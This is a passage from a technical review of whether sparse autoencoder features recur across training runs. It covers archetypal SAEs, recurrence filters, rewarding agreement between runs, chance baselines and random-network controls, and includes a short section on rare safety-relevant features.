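The runs with the lowest final distance began at 0 and moved apart to 0.068, while the ordinary runs with random starts began with largely unrelated dictionaries and converged to 0.433. Ranking the methods by final distance therefore places runs that moved slightly apart above runs that moved much closer together.

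### Runs that start apart

Researchers can see stabilization only if they measure the distance throughout training. Brzozowski and Chung did this in a separate experiment. They again used layer 6 of Pythia-160M, but with different text (the Pile), and trained dictionaries of 4,096 directions on 50 million tokens. They used nearest-neighbour matching to save time, so these distances aren't comparable with the ones in the table.

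They randomised the archetypal SAE's starting weights W and corrections Λ, so its runs began about 0.88 apart. By a rough calculation, two unrelated sets of 4,096 random directions would be that far apart. The archetypal SAE stabilised during training, but more slowly than ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts. After 50 million tokens, the distance between runs had fallen to about 0.35 for the archetypal SAE and about 0.17 for the ordinary ones.

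Archetypal runs with a shared start stayed at a distance of about zero throughout. This is hard to reconcile with the distance of 0.170 between such runs on Pythia in the other experiment. The experiments used different text, training lengths and distance measures, and any of these could explain the discrepancy. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that δ keeps the runs close together, but δ limits only Λ, and training can also change W.

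The random start may have been unfair to archetypal SAEs. An average of many centroids with random weights lies close to the mean of the data, which Brzozowski and Chung had moved to zero. The random values in Λ could then have determined most of the starting directions, which would defeat the purpose of building them from data. A better test would start each run from different centroids. This would have been easy in the original DINOv2 experiment, which had 32,000 centroids and only 2,000 directions. The pseudocode would have used the first 2,000 centroids in every run, but a second run could have used the next 2,000. Researchers could also run k-means again for each SAE with a new seed. If the runs then converged, the constraint would be part of the reason.

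A falling distance between runs is better evidence than a low final distance, but it shows that the data made the runs converge only if nothing else connected them. In MFR, runs with different starts would also move closer together, because doing so lowers the loss. The archetypal runs with random starts still shared a set of centroids, which may have accounted for some of their convergence. Stabilization also doesn't rule out shared errors, such as k-means runs that all find three clusters in data that contain two.

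### How an uncentred mean raises the score

Brzozowski and Chung's second objection is to cosine similarity itself. It measures the angle between two vectors as seen from zero, but a network's activations often cluster around a point some way from zero. Suppose two centroids lie at (3, 1) and (3, −1), so their mean is (3, 0). They lie in opposite directions from that mean, yet their cosine similarity is 0.8. Subtracting the mean turns them into (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1.

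Real centroids show the same effect. When Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean, the average similarity between pairs of centroids fell from 0.362 to 0.002 on Pythia-160M and from 0.298 to −0.001 on DINOv2.

This problem especially affects archetypal SAEs. The weights in each row of W add up to 1, so every weighted average of centroids contains the full mean, whereas an ordinary SAE can represent the mean in its decoder bias. Averaging makes the problem worse because the differences between centroids partly cancel out while the mean remains. With the Pythia figure, two directions that each averaged ten unrelated centroids would have a similarity of about 0.85, even if they had no centroid in common.

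The size of the inflation depends on how well the directions already match. If the mean makes up a share p of each vector's squared length, and the rest of the two vectors has a similarity of c, then roughly

similarity = p + (1 − p)c

With p = 0.362, an unrelated pair scores 0.36 instead of 0. A pair with a centred similarity of only 0.53 reaches the usual matching threshold of 0.7, while a pair at 0.9 rises only to 0.94. The mean therefore inflates the scores of poor matches much more than those of good ones.

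It is unclear how much this affected the original result. Fel and colleagues state that they standardised their data, which includes subtracting the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or the accompanying software. The original table allows a rough check because it gives each dictionary's "stable rank", the total squared length of its directions divided by the part that lies along their strongest common line. The archetypal SAE's stable rank was 5.89, so that line accounted for about 17% of the total, compared with 0.7% for TopK. Even if the whole 17% came from an uncentred mean, it would raise a similarity of 0.91 only to about 0.93. The mean alone can't explain the rise from 0.542, and the ablations, which used centred data, suggest that the starting dictionary was the larger cause.

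Repeated directions can raise the score as well. In *Beyond SAEs*, one version of the proposed method had a similarity of 0.85 between runs on the image model CLIP, but 5,564 of its 12,288 directions were near-copies of others. Adding a penalty that removed nearly all of these copies lowered the similarity to 0.78. Deleting the copies from the first version before comparing runs also lowered its score. The more stable of two dictionaries may therefore contain fewer distinct features.

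### Checks that don't depend on agreement

None of this shows that archetypal SAEs find worse features. When Fel and colleagues also tested their dictionaries against outside information, the archetypal SAEs did much better than ordinary ones. Brzozowski and Chung didn't repeat those tests and leave open whether the constraint has benefits other than stability.

One test uses image classifiers. The last layer of a classifier has one direction for each class, such as a breed of dog, and the class's score depends on how far the activation extends in that direction. The network certainly uses these directions. For each one, Fel and colleagues found the most similar direction in an SAE's dictionary, then averaged the similarities. The results for the largest dictionaries, which had about 32,000 directions, were as follows.

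| Classifier | TopK | Archetypal without Λ | Archetypal with Λ (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.168 | 0.400 | 0.558 |
| ResNet | 0.313 | 0.613 | 0.621 |
| ViT | 0.294 | 0.372 | 0.501 |

The advantage did not hold with only 512 directions on ConvNeXt, where the version with δ = 1 scored 0.117, below TopK's 0.168. A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that the k-means centroids might have scored well before any SAE was trained on them. Centroids are averages of similar activations, and a class's direction in a trained classifier often resembles the average activation for that class. Scoring the starting dictionary would have settled this.

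The other test measures how well an SAE recovers known objects. Fel and colleagues generated twelve sets of collages. Each set used 9 to 20 objects, such as gems or birds, and each collage combined four of them. They ran the collages through a vision model and trained an SAE on the activations, with one latent per object. For each object, they picked the latent and firing threshold that best predicted whether the object was in the image. On DINOv2, the average accuracy was 0.948 for archetypal SAEs without Λ and 0.945 with it, compared with 0.814 for TopK. The gap was similar on the three other vision models.

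That gap is larger than it looks, because a latent that never fires would be right whenever its object is absent, which is about 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% with 20. TopK's 0.814 may therefore be only modestly better than no detection at all. The centroid start can't fully explain the archetypal result, since k-means by itself scored only 0.768. But an ordinary SAE might also do well if it started from centroids, and neither paper reports that comparison, though the same control made a difference for stability.

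If the centroids lie close to true features, starting every run from them could be a sensible way to find those features, but the runs' agreement would be weak evidence that the features are real.

The critique covers only one image class and one layer of one small language model. It tests each method at a single setting and doesn't indicate how much the distances would vary if someone repeated the experiments. Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that other settings or longer training might change the ranking. They also developed aligned training, a competing way to make SAEs stable, which is a reason to want an independent replication. But their central point doesn't depend on their measurements, because the original pseudocode shows that runs with the same centroids start with the same dictionary.

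Few independent comparisons exist. *Beyond SAEs* notes that stability studies use such different settings that it is unclear whether the gains reported for archetypal SAEs and similar methods would hold under the same conditions. Its own comparison covers six earlier kinds of SAE but not archetypal ones.

Fel and colleagues appear not to have published a reply. Before the critique came out, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) had used an archetypal SAE with 32,000 directions to study DINOv2 in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. They credited the constraint with making the dictionary reproducible and suggested why it might suit such models. Each attention head, a part of the network that moves information between image patches, outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the model adds up the outputs of its heads. Activations might therefore be sums of weighted averages of a few landmark points. If so, building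 directions from data points would reflect how the network works. This is an argument for the method's accuracy, but it doesn't show that separate runs converge.

### Stability and recovery in the same paper

The original results also show that a method can be stable without recovering known objects well. The table combines two sets of DINOv2 results from Fel and colleagues. Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF are older techniques that factor the data into a dictionary and non-negative activations. In Convex-NMF, as in the archetypal SAE, each direction is a weighted average of data points.

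| Method | Stability | Variance explained | Object recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex-NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% | 0.765 |
| Archetypal SAE, with Λ | 0.927 | 89.3% | 0.945 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% | 0.830 |
| Standard SAE (L1) | 0.710 | 83.9% | 0.805 |
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% | 0.814 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.539 | 89.9% | 0.801 |

Convex-NMF was the most stable method but the worst at recovering objects. TopK was among the least stable but recovered them better. Without the archetypal SAE, the other five methods show no clear relation between stability and object recovery. Convex-NMF and the archetypal SAE had similar constraints and almost the same stability, but Convex-NMF scored 0.765 on object recovery and the archetypal SAE scored 0.945.

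However, the two columns come from different experiments. The stability scores are for dictionaries of 2,000 directions, trained on activations from patches of ordinary photographs. The recovery scores are for dictionaries of 9 to 20 directions, trained on one activation for each collage. Very small dictionaries can be much more stable than large ones, as Venhoff and colleagues found with their 15 latents. In the recovery test, the TopK SAEs may therefore have been quite stable, and Convex-NMF may have been less stable than its score of 0.933 suggests. The table shows that a method's stability in one setting doesn't predict its accuracy in another. Showing that particular dictionaries were both stable and wrong would require measuring stability and recovery on the same runs.

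*Beyond SAEs* used synthetic data to compare agreement between runs with recovery of the true features, and found that the two were closely related. The researchers trained several kinds of SAE in 16 settings, with three seeds each, and compared every dictionary with the other runs and with the true features. Across methods and settings, the correlation between similarity to other runs and similarity to the true features was 0.90. For the latents' activations, the correlation was 0.99. But the true features in these data were active independently of one another, which ruled out the absorption errors that runs are likely to share. The researchers say that agreement between seeds doesn't establish that the features are true, and recommend it only as a complementary measure.

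## What is lost when only recurring features are kept?

Researchers who distrust features that appear in only one run can discard them, but keeping only recurring features also removes true features that only some runs find. How much is lost depends on what the non-recurring features are, which Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs to investigate.

### How often each feature reappears

All 96 SAEs were TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 64. They trained on the same billion tokens of GPT-2 activations in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. Gerasimov and colleagues chose one SAE as the anchor and counted, for each of its features, how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature. Dividing this count by 95 gives an estimate of the feature's reappearance probability, which is 0.8 for a feature found in 76 of the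 other SAEs.

The mean probability that a feature would recur was about 0.75. Of all the features, 52.2% were classed as stable, with a probability of at least 0.95, and 9.8% as unstable, with a probability of at most 0.05. The other 38% must recur in about 60% of runs on average to produce that mean. A filter that kept only the stable features would therefore remove nearly half of the dictionary.

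The unstable share varied widely with the setting. In dictionaries of 16,384 latents, it was 21.9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, 3.1% at layer 10, and 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. With 65,536 latents at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it was 46.8%. Longer training reduced it at first, but in the main setting it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### Do recurring features matter more?

Stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues compared deleting N stable features with deleting 4N unstable ones. The 4N unstable features fire about 1.6 times as often in total as the N stable ones, so the comparison should, if anything, exaggerate the importance of unstable features. Deleting the stable features still did far more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction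 replaced its activations.

This is good evidence that stable features matter more on ordinary text. The comparison left out the 38% in between, so it provides no evidence about them. It also averages over many tokens, so a feature with a large effect on a few unusual inputs would hardly show up.

Stable and unstable features also differ in content. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, and the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable features but only 11.3% of those for stable ones. "Phrase" appeared in 32.0% of the explanations for stable features and 4.1% of those for unstable ones. One unstable feature responded to words beginning with "Tor", while one stable feature responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 sorted 100 features into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

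A feature that responds to spelling can still be real. In the absorption experiments described earlier, for example, Gemma-2-2B used a "starts with S" direction to name a word's first letter. The explanations show that a recurrence filter would remove a particular kind of feature, but they don't show that those features are useless to the network.

### Different axes for the same plane

Unstable features seem to share a region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues used a measure called effective rank to estimate how many dimensions each group occupies. In sets of equal size, the stable features spread over about 620 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions and the unstable ones over about 450 to 500. The region that the unstable features occupied in one run also contained most of those from other runs. This overlap alone isn't strong evidence of a shared region, because a random direction would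 have about 65% of its squared length inside any 500-dimensional region.

They got better evidence by training a classifier to pick out one run's unstable features from their directions alone. It worked nearly as well on other runs. Its F1 score, which balances missed features against false alarms, was between 0.67 and 0.73, depending on the definition of unstable. Labelling every feature unstable would have scored about 0.2. So even when runs learn different unstable features, those features lie in much the same part of the space.

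For example, suppose run A describes a plane with two directions, east and north, and run B uses northeast and southeast. For the point 3 units east and 1 unit north, run A's reconstruction is 3 times east plus 1 times north, and run B's is about 2.83 times northeast plus 1.41 times southeast. Both reconstructions are exact and use two latents. If activations can be negative, the same is true of almost every point in the plane.

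Each of B's directions has a similarity of 0.71 to its closest match in A, which barely passes the usual threshold. Matches can be much worse in regions with more dimensions. A direction midway between ten perpendicular axes has a similarity of only 0.32 to each.

If most of the data lay along east and north, sparsity would favour A's pair, because A would need only one latent for most points. If the data are spread evenly around the plane, neither pair is better, and only the plane itself is a fact about the data.

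Rewarding agreement would hide this. With α = 3, MFR gives the mismatch between A and B a penalty of 3 × (1 − 0.71), or about 0.88, which disappears once both runs use the same pair. Every pair at right angles reconstructs the plane equally well, so the runs could settle on A's pair, B's pair or any pair in between. Researchers would see two features that recur perfectly, with no sign that the choice was arbitrary. Filtering for recurrence instead of rewarding agreement could discard both pairs, which are the only evidence of the plane.

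#### True features that fail to recur

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on synthetic data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features unrestricted directions and confined the other 20 to a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. A strict recurrence filter would therefore have removed nearly all trace of those 20 true features.

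The SAEs don't seem to have recovered the plane cleanly either. If each run had scattered 20 latents around it, nearly every latent would have had a match within 45 degrees by chance. Many latents probably pointed partly out of the plane or had stopped firing. Still, different runs learned regions that were clearly more alike than chance would explain.

The data also contained more information about the 20 features than the SAEs' directions did. The researchers selected activations where exactly one unstable latent was active and subtracted the part the SAE attributed to stable latents. This left about one true feature from the plane. Sorting these remainders into 20 clusters gave directions much closer to the true features. The procedure requires knowing how many features to look for, so it isn't yet practical, but it shows that features can fail to recur because of the SAE's limitations.

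The synthetic data show that a shared plane is enough to cause instability. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the data don't prove every unstable feature in a language model has this cause.

### A dictionary made from recurring features

The same researchers also built the kind of dictionary that a recurrence filter would produce:

1. Go through the features of several runs and add each one to a pool, unless its similarity to a feature already there is at least 0.7.
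2. Estimate the reappearance probability of every feature in the pool.
3. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 features with the highest probabilities.
4. Train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

The result reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. An SAE built from the least recurrent features in the pool did worse than one that started from random weights and had the same brief training. But an SAE built from a random sample of the pool came close to the best one. Each recurring feature enters the pool only once, while every run adds its own unstable features, so a random sample from a large pool should contain many unstable features. Good reconstruction may therefore not require keeping only recurring features.

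On standard benchmarks, the results were mixed.

| Test | What it measures | Ordinary SAE | SAE from recurring features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How well one latent identifies a known concept | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Automated interpretation | How well explanations predict when latents fire | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting latents removes an unwanted association | 0.269 | 0.258 |
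| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting one class's latents affects only that class | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The new SAE did slightly better on the two tests that read its latents, but 4% and 16% worse on the two that intervene on them. The results have no margins of error, so these differences could be noise. None of the four tests was designed to check whether rare features survive.

The brief training in step 4 partly undid the selection. In Gerasimov and colleagues' example, every selected feature began with a reappearance probability of at least about 0.3, but some fell below that after training. They conclude that less stable directions can help reconstruction and aren't just random artefacts. The reconstruction loss therefore moves the dictionary away from the features that the filter chose. Gadgil and colleagues' ensembles avoid this conflict by keeping the features of every run,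 but they contain many near-copies.

### Can a feature be useful without recurring?

Paulo and Belrose tested whether the latents that appeared in only one of their runs have clear meanings. A language model wrote an explanation of every latent in two SAEs. A model then tried to use each explanation to tell 100 passages that activate the latent from 100 that don't. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would score 0.5.

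Latents that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but a substantial fraction of those found in only one run also scored well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. It scored 0.865, but its similarity to its partner in the other run was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose selected this example for its contrast, so it shows what a filter can remove but may not be typical.

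A clear explanation doesn't prove that the network uses a feature. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many latents still received high explanation scores, but stable features nearly disappeared. Recurrence can therefore reveal a failure that explanation scores don't detect, so it is worth measuring even if one doesn't use it as a filter.

Dictionaries can also be useful when few of their features recur. Ghosh and colleagues tested how accurately a single latent could identify a known concept, and their SAEs trained on 5 million tokens did about as well as those trained on 500 million. Yet in the Gemma-2-2B example described earlier, keeping only the features that recurred in the larger run would have discarded 98% of the smaller run's dictionary. The runs used different amounts of data, so this doesn't show how two equally well-trained runs would compare.

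### Recurring features need not be basic units

Conversely, some features recur but aren't the basic units that researchers hoped to find. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its members can't be divided into smaller meaningful parts. They tested SAEs of different sizes for completeness and atomicity.

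One test of completeness inserted latents from a larger GPT-2 SAE into a smaller one. Some latents made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already had. Others improved it, so the smaller SAE had missed something. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", while the closest latents in an SAE with 768 had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On inputs that activated this latent, the smaller SAE's error was 22% higher than on other inputs, and the larger SAE's was 13% higher.

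To test whether latents are atomic, they trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. It approximated each direction by combining about four of 2,304 more general ones. The parts of a latent for Albert Einstein included science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given explanations of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these decompositions are far from complete.

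Sparsity can favour latents that combine features. Suppose each input is a shape with one of three colours and one of three forms. A small SAE could use six latents, one for each colour and each form, and activate two at a time. A larger SAE could use nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and activate only one at a time. SAEs of the same size might agree perfectly across runs, while SAEs of different sizes match only weakly. Agreement between SAEs of the same size therefore doesn't show which set of latents is closer to the features the network uses.

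The GPT-2 SAEs in this line of research had an L1 penalty and fairly small dictionaries. According to Paulo and Belrose, earlier studies, including the one by Leask and colleagues, found that over 90% of the latents in such SAEs recurred with another seed. Keeping only the recurring latents would have left these dictionaries almost intact, but it would not have made them complete or atomic.

Some concepts may have no single direction to recover. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts that lie along curves or surfaces. In Llama-3.1-8B, the days of the week form a loop, and moving an activation gradually from Wednesday to Thursday changes the model's output smoothly. This suggests the model uses the whole loop.

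An SAE can represent such a shape with a few directions that span it, or with many latents that each cover a small part. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama mixed the two approaches. Among the latents for years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade. The researchers suggest that different seeds may give "different but equally valid decompositions", since several sets of directions can describe the same shape. A filter that treats each latent separately could then keep the latents for some parts of the shape and discard those for the rest.

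They recommend studying groups of latents instead. They found the groups by looking at which latents fire together or exclude one another, which worked better than comparing decoder directions. Standard measures of recurrence compare directions one at a time and could miss a group that recurs as a whole.

### Crowded features recur more often

Training many SAEs to measure recurrence takes a lot of compute. Lim and colleagues predict recurrence using six statistics from a single run. Their best predictor was neighbour crowding, the average similarity between a feature's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. The other five were how often the feature fires, how strongly it fires, how much it contributes to reconstruction, and the length and bias of its encoder row.

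Crowding alone had an AUROC of 0.816 (the share of stable-unstable pairs ranked correctly), not far below the 0.869 for all six statistics together. The task was easier than sorting a whole dictionary because it excluded features that recurred in only one of the two other runs.

Features in crowded regions recurred more than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. They had reasoned that every run would have to find the isolated features, while a crowded region would leave room for different choices. They suggest that crowded regions represent important concepts to which every run devotes many latents. It may instead be that any direction in a crowded region will have a close match, but their comparison of activations, described earlier, counts against this, because best matches fired together most consistently in the most crowded regions. This evidence concerns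 features that recur, so unstable features could still be arbitrary axes for a shared region.

The prediction also transfers between models. A classifier trained on Pythia-70m scored 0.819 on Pythia-410m, close to the 0.831 of a classifier trained on Pythia-410m's own features. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772, compared with 0.823, but only after the researchers rescaled the statistics to suit GPT-2.

This would reduce the compute a recurrence filter needs, but the classifier learned to predict whether a feature recurs, not whether it is real. For instance, absorption adds the same general direction to many specific latents, which could make them more crowded and more likely to pass the filter.

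The results also don't cover the rarest features, because Lim and colleagues excluded any feature that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or less than about once every 13,000 tokens.

### What happens to rare features that matter for safety

Rare features tend to recur less often across training runs, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, also reports. Keeping only recurring features therefore tends to discard rare ones. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) point out in *Decoding Dark Matter* that rare features "may represent potential risks or safety violations". None of the filtering studies above tested whether a known safety-relevant feature survived, so the size of this loss is unknown.

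Keeping only recurring features could discard many true ones, especially rare ones. Suppose a feature must recur in all three further runs to be kept. A common true feature with a 95% chance of recurring in each run would be kept with a probability of 0.86, while a rare one with a 20% chance would be kept with a probability of 0.008.

Failure to recur is also weak evidence against a rare feature. Suppose that 30% of rare features are real, and that in each run a real one has a 20% chance of recurring and an artefact has a 10% chance. The probability of three failures is then 0.8³ = 0.512 for a real feature and 0.9³ = 0.729 for an artefact, so three failures lower the probability that a feature is real only from 0.30 to 0.23. For a common feature, the same three failures would be almost conclusive. Researchers should therefore judge a feature against others that fire about as often, instead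 of applying one threshold to the whole dictionary.

Many rare concepts are missing from the runs before any features are filtered out. The unstable features in the main GPT-2 experiment fired about once in 550 tokens on average, which is more often than many specific concepts appear. Muhamed and colleagues cite an estimate that capturing a concept found once in a billion tokens may take an SAE with a billion features. If no run learns a concept, pooling runs won't recover it.

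Their remedy is to make the concept less rare during training. They start from a few examples, retrieve related text from a large corpus, and continue training a general SAE on that text. They also try a loss that gives more weight to badly reconstructed inputs:

tilted loss = (1/t) · log(average of e^(t × loss))

Suppose 99 tokens each have a loss of 1 and one rare token has a loss of 10. The ordinary average is 1.09, and reducing the rare token's loss to 1 lowers it by only 0.09. With t = 1, the same change lowers the tilted loss from 5.41 to 1, so training with the tilted loss rewards representing the rare token much more strongly.

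Muhamed and colleagues found that, on physics text, an SAE trained on retrieved text represented more of the rare words than one that continued training on general text. They didn't report whether the rare features recurred across seeds. If runs are more likely to learn features that are common in their training data, then training on text where a rare feature is more common should make it recur in more runs, but nobody has yet shown this for features such as deception.

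Researchers can also directly test a feature from a single run. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first published in 2024, describes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that fired on errors in Python, C and Scheme code but not on a typing error in English prose. The model reported an error in correct code when the researchers forced the feature to a high value, and ignored a real error when they forced it to a strongly negative one. These results are evidence that the feature affects the model's behaviour, and they don't depend on a second run. Researchers who keep only recurring features may discard some that would have passed such a test.

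## Which tests could show that agreed features are real?

Forcing a single feature up or down, as in the code-error experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, is slow, so researchers with thousands of agreed features also need faster tests. Each test can expose only some kinds of artefact. The tests below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. Researchers have applied most of them to independently trained runs, but almost none to features from runs rewarded for agreeing.

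### Training without the reward

Four checks need only more training runs. Marks and colleagues report none of them for MFR.

The simplest test is to train fresh SAEs on the same activations, with new seeds and no reward for agreement, and look for the rewarded features in them. If a group of runs agreed on a direction only because the loss rewarded agreement, most fresh runs should lack it. The result needs a baseline, such as the 42% of latents that two ordinary runs shared in Paulo and Belrose's main experiment. If rewarded features appeared in fresh runs no more often than ordinary features do, the reward would have increased agreement only within the group.

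A low rate could also mean that the reward helps SAEs find true features that ordinary runs miss. Training a second rewarded group helps separate the two explanations. A feature that is missing from both the second group and the fresh runs is probably an accident of the first group. If it appears in the second group but not in the fresh runs, the reward reliably leads SAEs to it, whether or not the feature is real. If it appears in both, the reward isn't responsible for it, though it could still be an error that all the runs share.

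Another check is to train the runs until they agree, then set α to zero and keep training. Agreed directions that made reconstruction worse should then diverge between runs. The nearest published case is the brief retraining of Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionary of recurring features, but those features came from separate runs with no reward for agreeing.

Runs can keep agreeing after the reward for agreement ends even if the features they agree on aren't real. In the earlier example of a plane that any two perpendicular directions describe equally well, switching to a different pair would not lower the loss. Researchers could test for this by rotating each dictionary slightly, in a different random direction, before training resumes. If the data lie mostly along east and north, every run should return to those directions. If the data are spread evenly, each run will stay near where the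 rotation left it, and the runs will no longer agree.

Varying α, the weight on the penalty for disagreement, would show how strong the penalty must be for runs to agree on each feature. If most runs share a feature at α = 0, they agree on it without the penalty. A feature is probably an artefact if runs agree on it only at a high α, and only with a clear rise in reconstruction error. The same tests would measure how much agreement on each feature adds to that error, which has not yet been measured. On GPT-2, Marks and colleagues report only one strength, with α set so that the penalty initially equalled the reconstruction loss.

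The last of the four checks uses data without features. Researchers can draw random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and correlations as the activations, then train a group of SAEs on them with the reward for agreement. MFR's penalty depends only on the weights, so it will push these SAEs to agree too. If 95% of their features matched, a 97% match rate on real activations would be little evidence that the features are real. Some agreement on Gaussian data comes from its directions of greatest variance rather than the reward, so the experiment also needs unrewarded SAEs trained on the same vectors.

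### How much agreement would chance produce?

Even a random direction has a nearest neighbour in another dictionary. The cosine similarity between two random directions in d dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, and the largest of many such similarities is several times that. By a rough calculation, a direction's best match among 32,768 random ones in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.15.

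Two abstracts from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference compare SAEs with this baseline. Liu derives the baseline mathematically in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* and predicts the scores of actual random dictionaries to within 0.03%. In a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113, the SAEs' reconstruction stopped improving within 20 epochs (passes over the data), but the similarity between runs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times chance.

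*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when SAEs are trained with little compute on a stored set of activations, reconstruction can look converged while the similarity between decoders is still within 1.5% of chance. Longer training raised the similarity, but agreement in when the features fired and what they did lagged behind. The MFR experiment on GPT-2 was also very short, so without the reward its SAEs may have agreed little more than random dictionaries would.

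Multiples of chance are hard to compare between models because chance similarity depends on the number of dimensions. On Pythia-410M, Liu's SAEs reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance, a higher multiple than 2.44. But chance is only about 0.1 in that model's 1,024 dimensions, so the similarity itself was probably near 0.5.

A score can also be far above chance for reasons that don't show the features are real. When Liu restarted latents that had stopped firing, the similarity between runs jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, about three times chance, but later fell below that of SAEs without restarts. Restarting methods often point dead latents at badly reconstructed inputs, and runs on the same data may share those inputs. Runs rewarded for agreeing will beat a random dictionary almost automatically, so they should be compared with a group rewarded in the same way but trained on data without features.

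#### Random features that pass standard benchmarks

Good benchmark scores can't make up for weak evidence from agreement. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared ordinary SAEs with three kinds whose training was restricted. The first kept its random decoder directions throughout training, the second could move each decoder direction only slightly from its random start, and the third kept a random encoder. On language models, these restricted SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones.

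| Measure | Handicapped SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Identifying known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Two SAEs with the same frozen random decoder would have a PW-MCC of exactly 1. They might also score well on all four measures, even though nothing about the network determined their directions. Fresh runs with different random decoders would show that the agreement came from the shared decoder.

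### Networks that have learned nothing

Some agreement may come from the text or the network's architecture rather than from anything the network learned. Training SAEs on a network with random weights can test this. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did so in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, then used it to judge whether the right words had been marked in a passage. In the larger models, random networks often scored close to trained ones.

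The scores fell to about chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced the vector for each word with new noise every time the word appeared. Random networks therefore seem to get their interpretable latents from the consistent link between a word and its vector. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions change from D to WD, but the sparse list z stays the same, so an SAE can still find it. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues found some evidence in toy models that these steps make the data look even sparser.

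The latents did differ in what they responded to. In trained networks, they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in random networks they tended to keep responding to only one token or a few.

If a feature recurred across SAEs trained on a random network, the recurrence couldn't come from anything the network had learned. The feature might still be real in one of the senses from the first section, because a word's vector helps generate the activations. But an untrained network has no learned computation that could use the feature.

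Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features nearly disappeared on a random GPT-2, and the result held across a wide range of similarity thresholds. This is good evidence that ordinary recurrence in GPT-2 depends on something the network learned. It doesn't rule out absorption, though. That error can occur only if the network represents both the general feature and the specific one, so a random network might not produce it at all.

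Nobody appears to have trained a group of runs on a random network while rewarding them for agreeing. The reward would probably restore much of the agreement that disappeared there without it. If it did, agreement within the group would no longer distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

### Changing the data and the network

If a direction reflects only one collection of text, an SAE trained on a different collection should not learn it. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a fixed set of basic features exists. They derive that, at the right sparsity, an SAE too small to learn them all should learn the most common features in its data, and a larger one should keep those and add rarer ones.

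The argument resembles choosing words for a short dictionary. Someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk could invent one word for the pair. Describing a lone tree would then take two words, the invented one and another to cancel the sidewalk. With separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk", the pair takes two words, but a lone tree or a lone sidewalk takes only one. Peng and colleagues prove that when inputs are varied enough, any smaller dictionary that describes them all exactly must use at least twice as many features for some input.

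The theory was tested on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. The shared percentage of principal components was mostly 0% and never above 15%.

The comparison with principal components is the most useful part, because a test that changes only the seed can't separate principal components from real features, while changing the data removes most of the principal components. But each comparison used a single network and the same SAE design, so it couldn't expose errors that come from either. Features that don't transfer may be real but too rare in the second dataset for an SAE to learn.

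The theory also predicts that a general feature lost to more specific ones in a medium-sized SAE will return in a larger one. Peng and colleagues found cases of this. On word prefixes, places and species, SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents were best at recovering features at every level of generality. Absorption may therefore shrink in large SAEs with the right sparsity. A feature that recurs in only one size of SAE also deserves less trust than one that recurs across sizes.

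#### Separate networks

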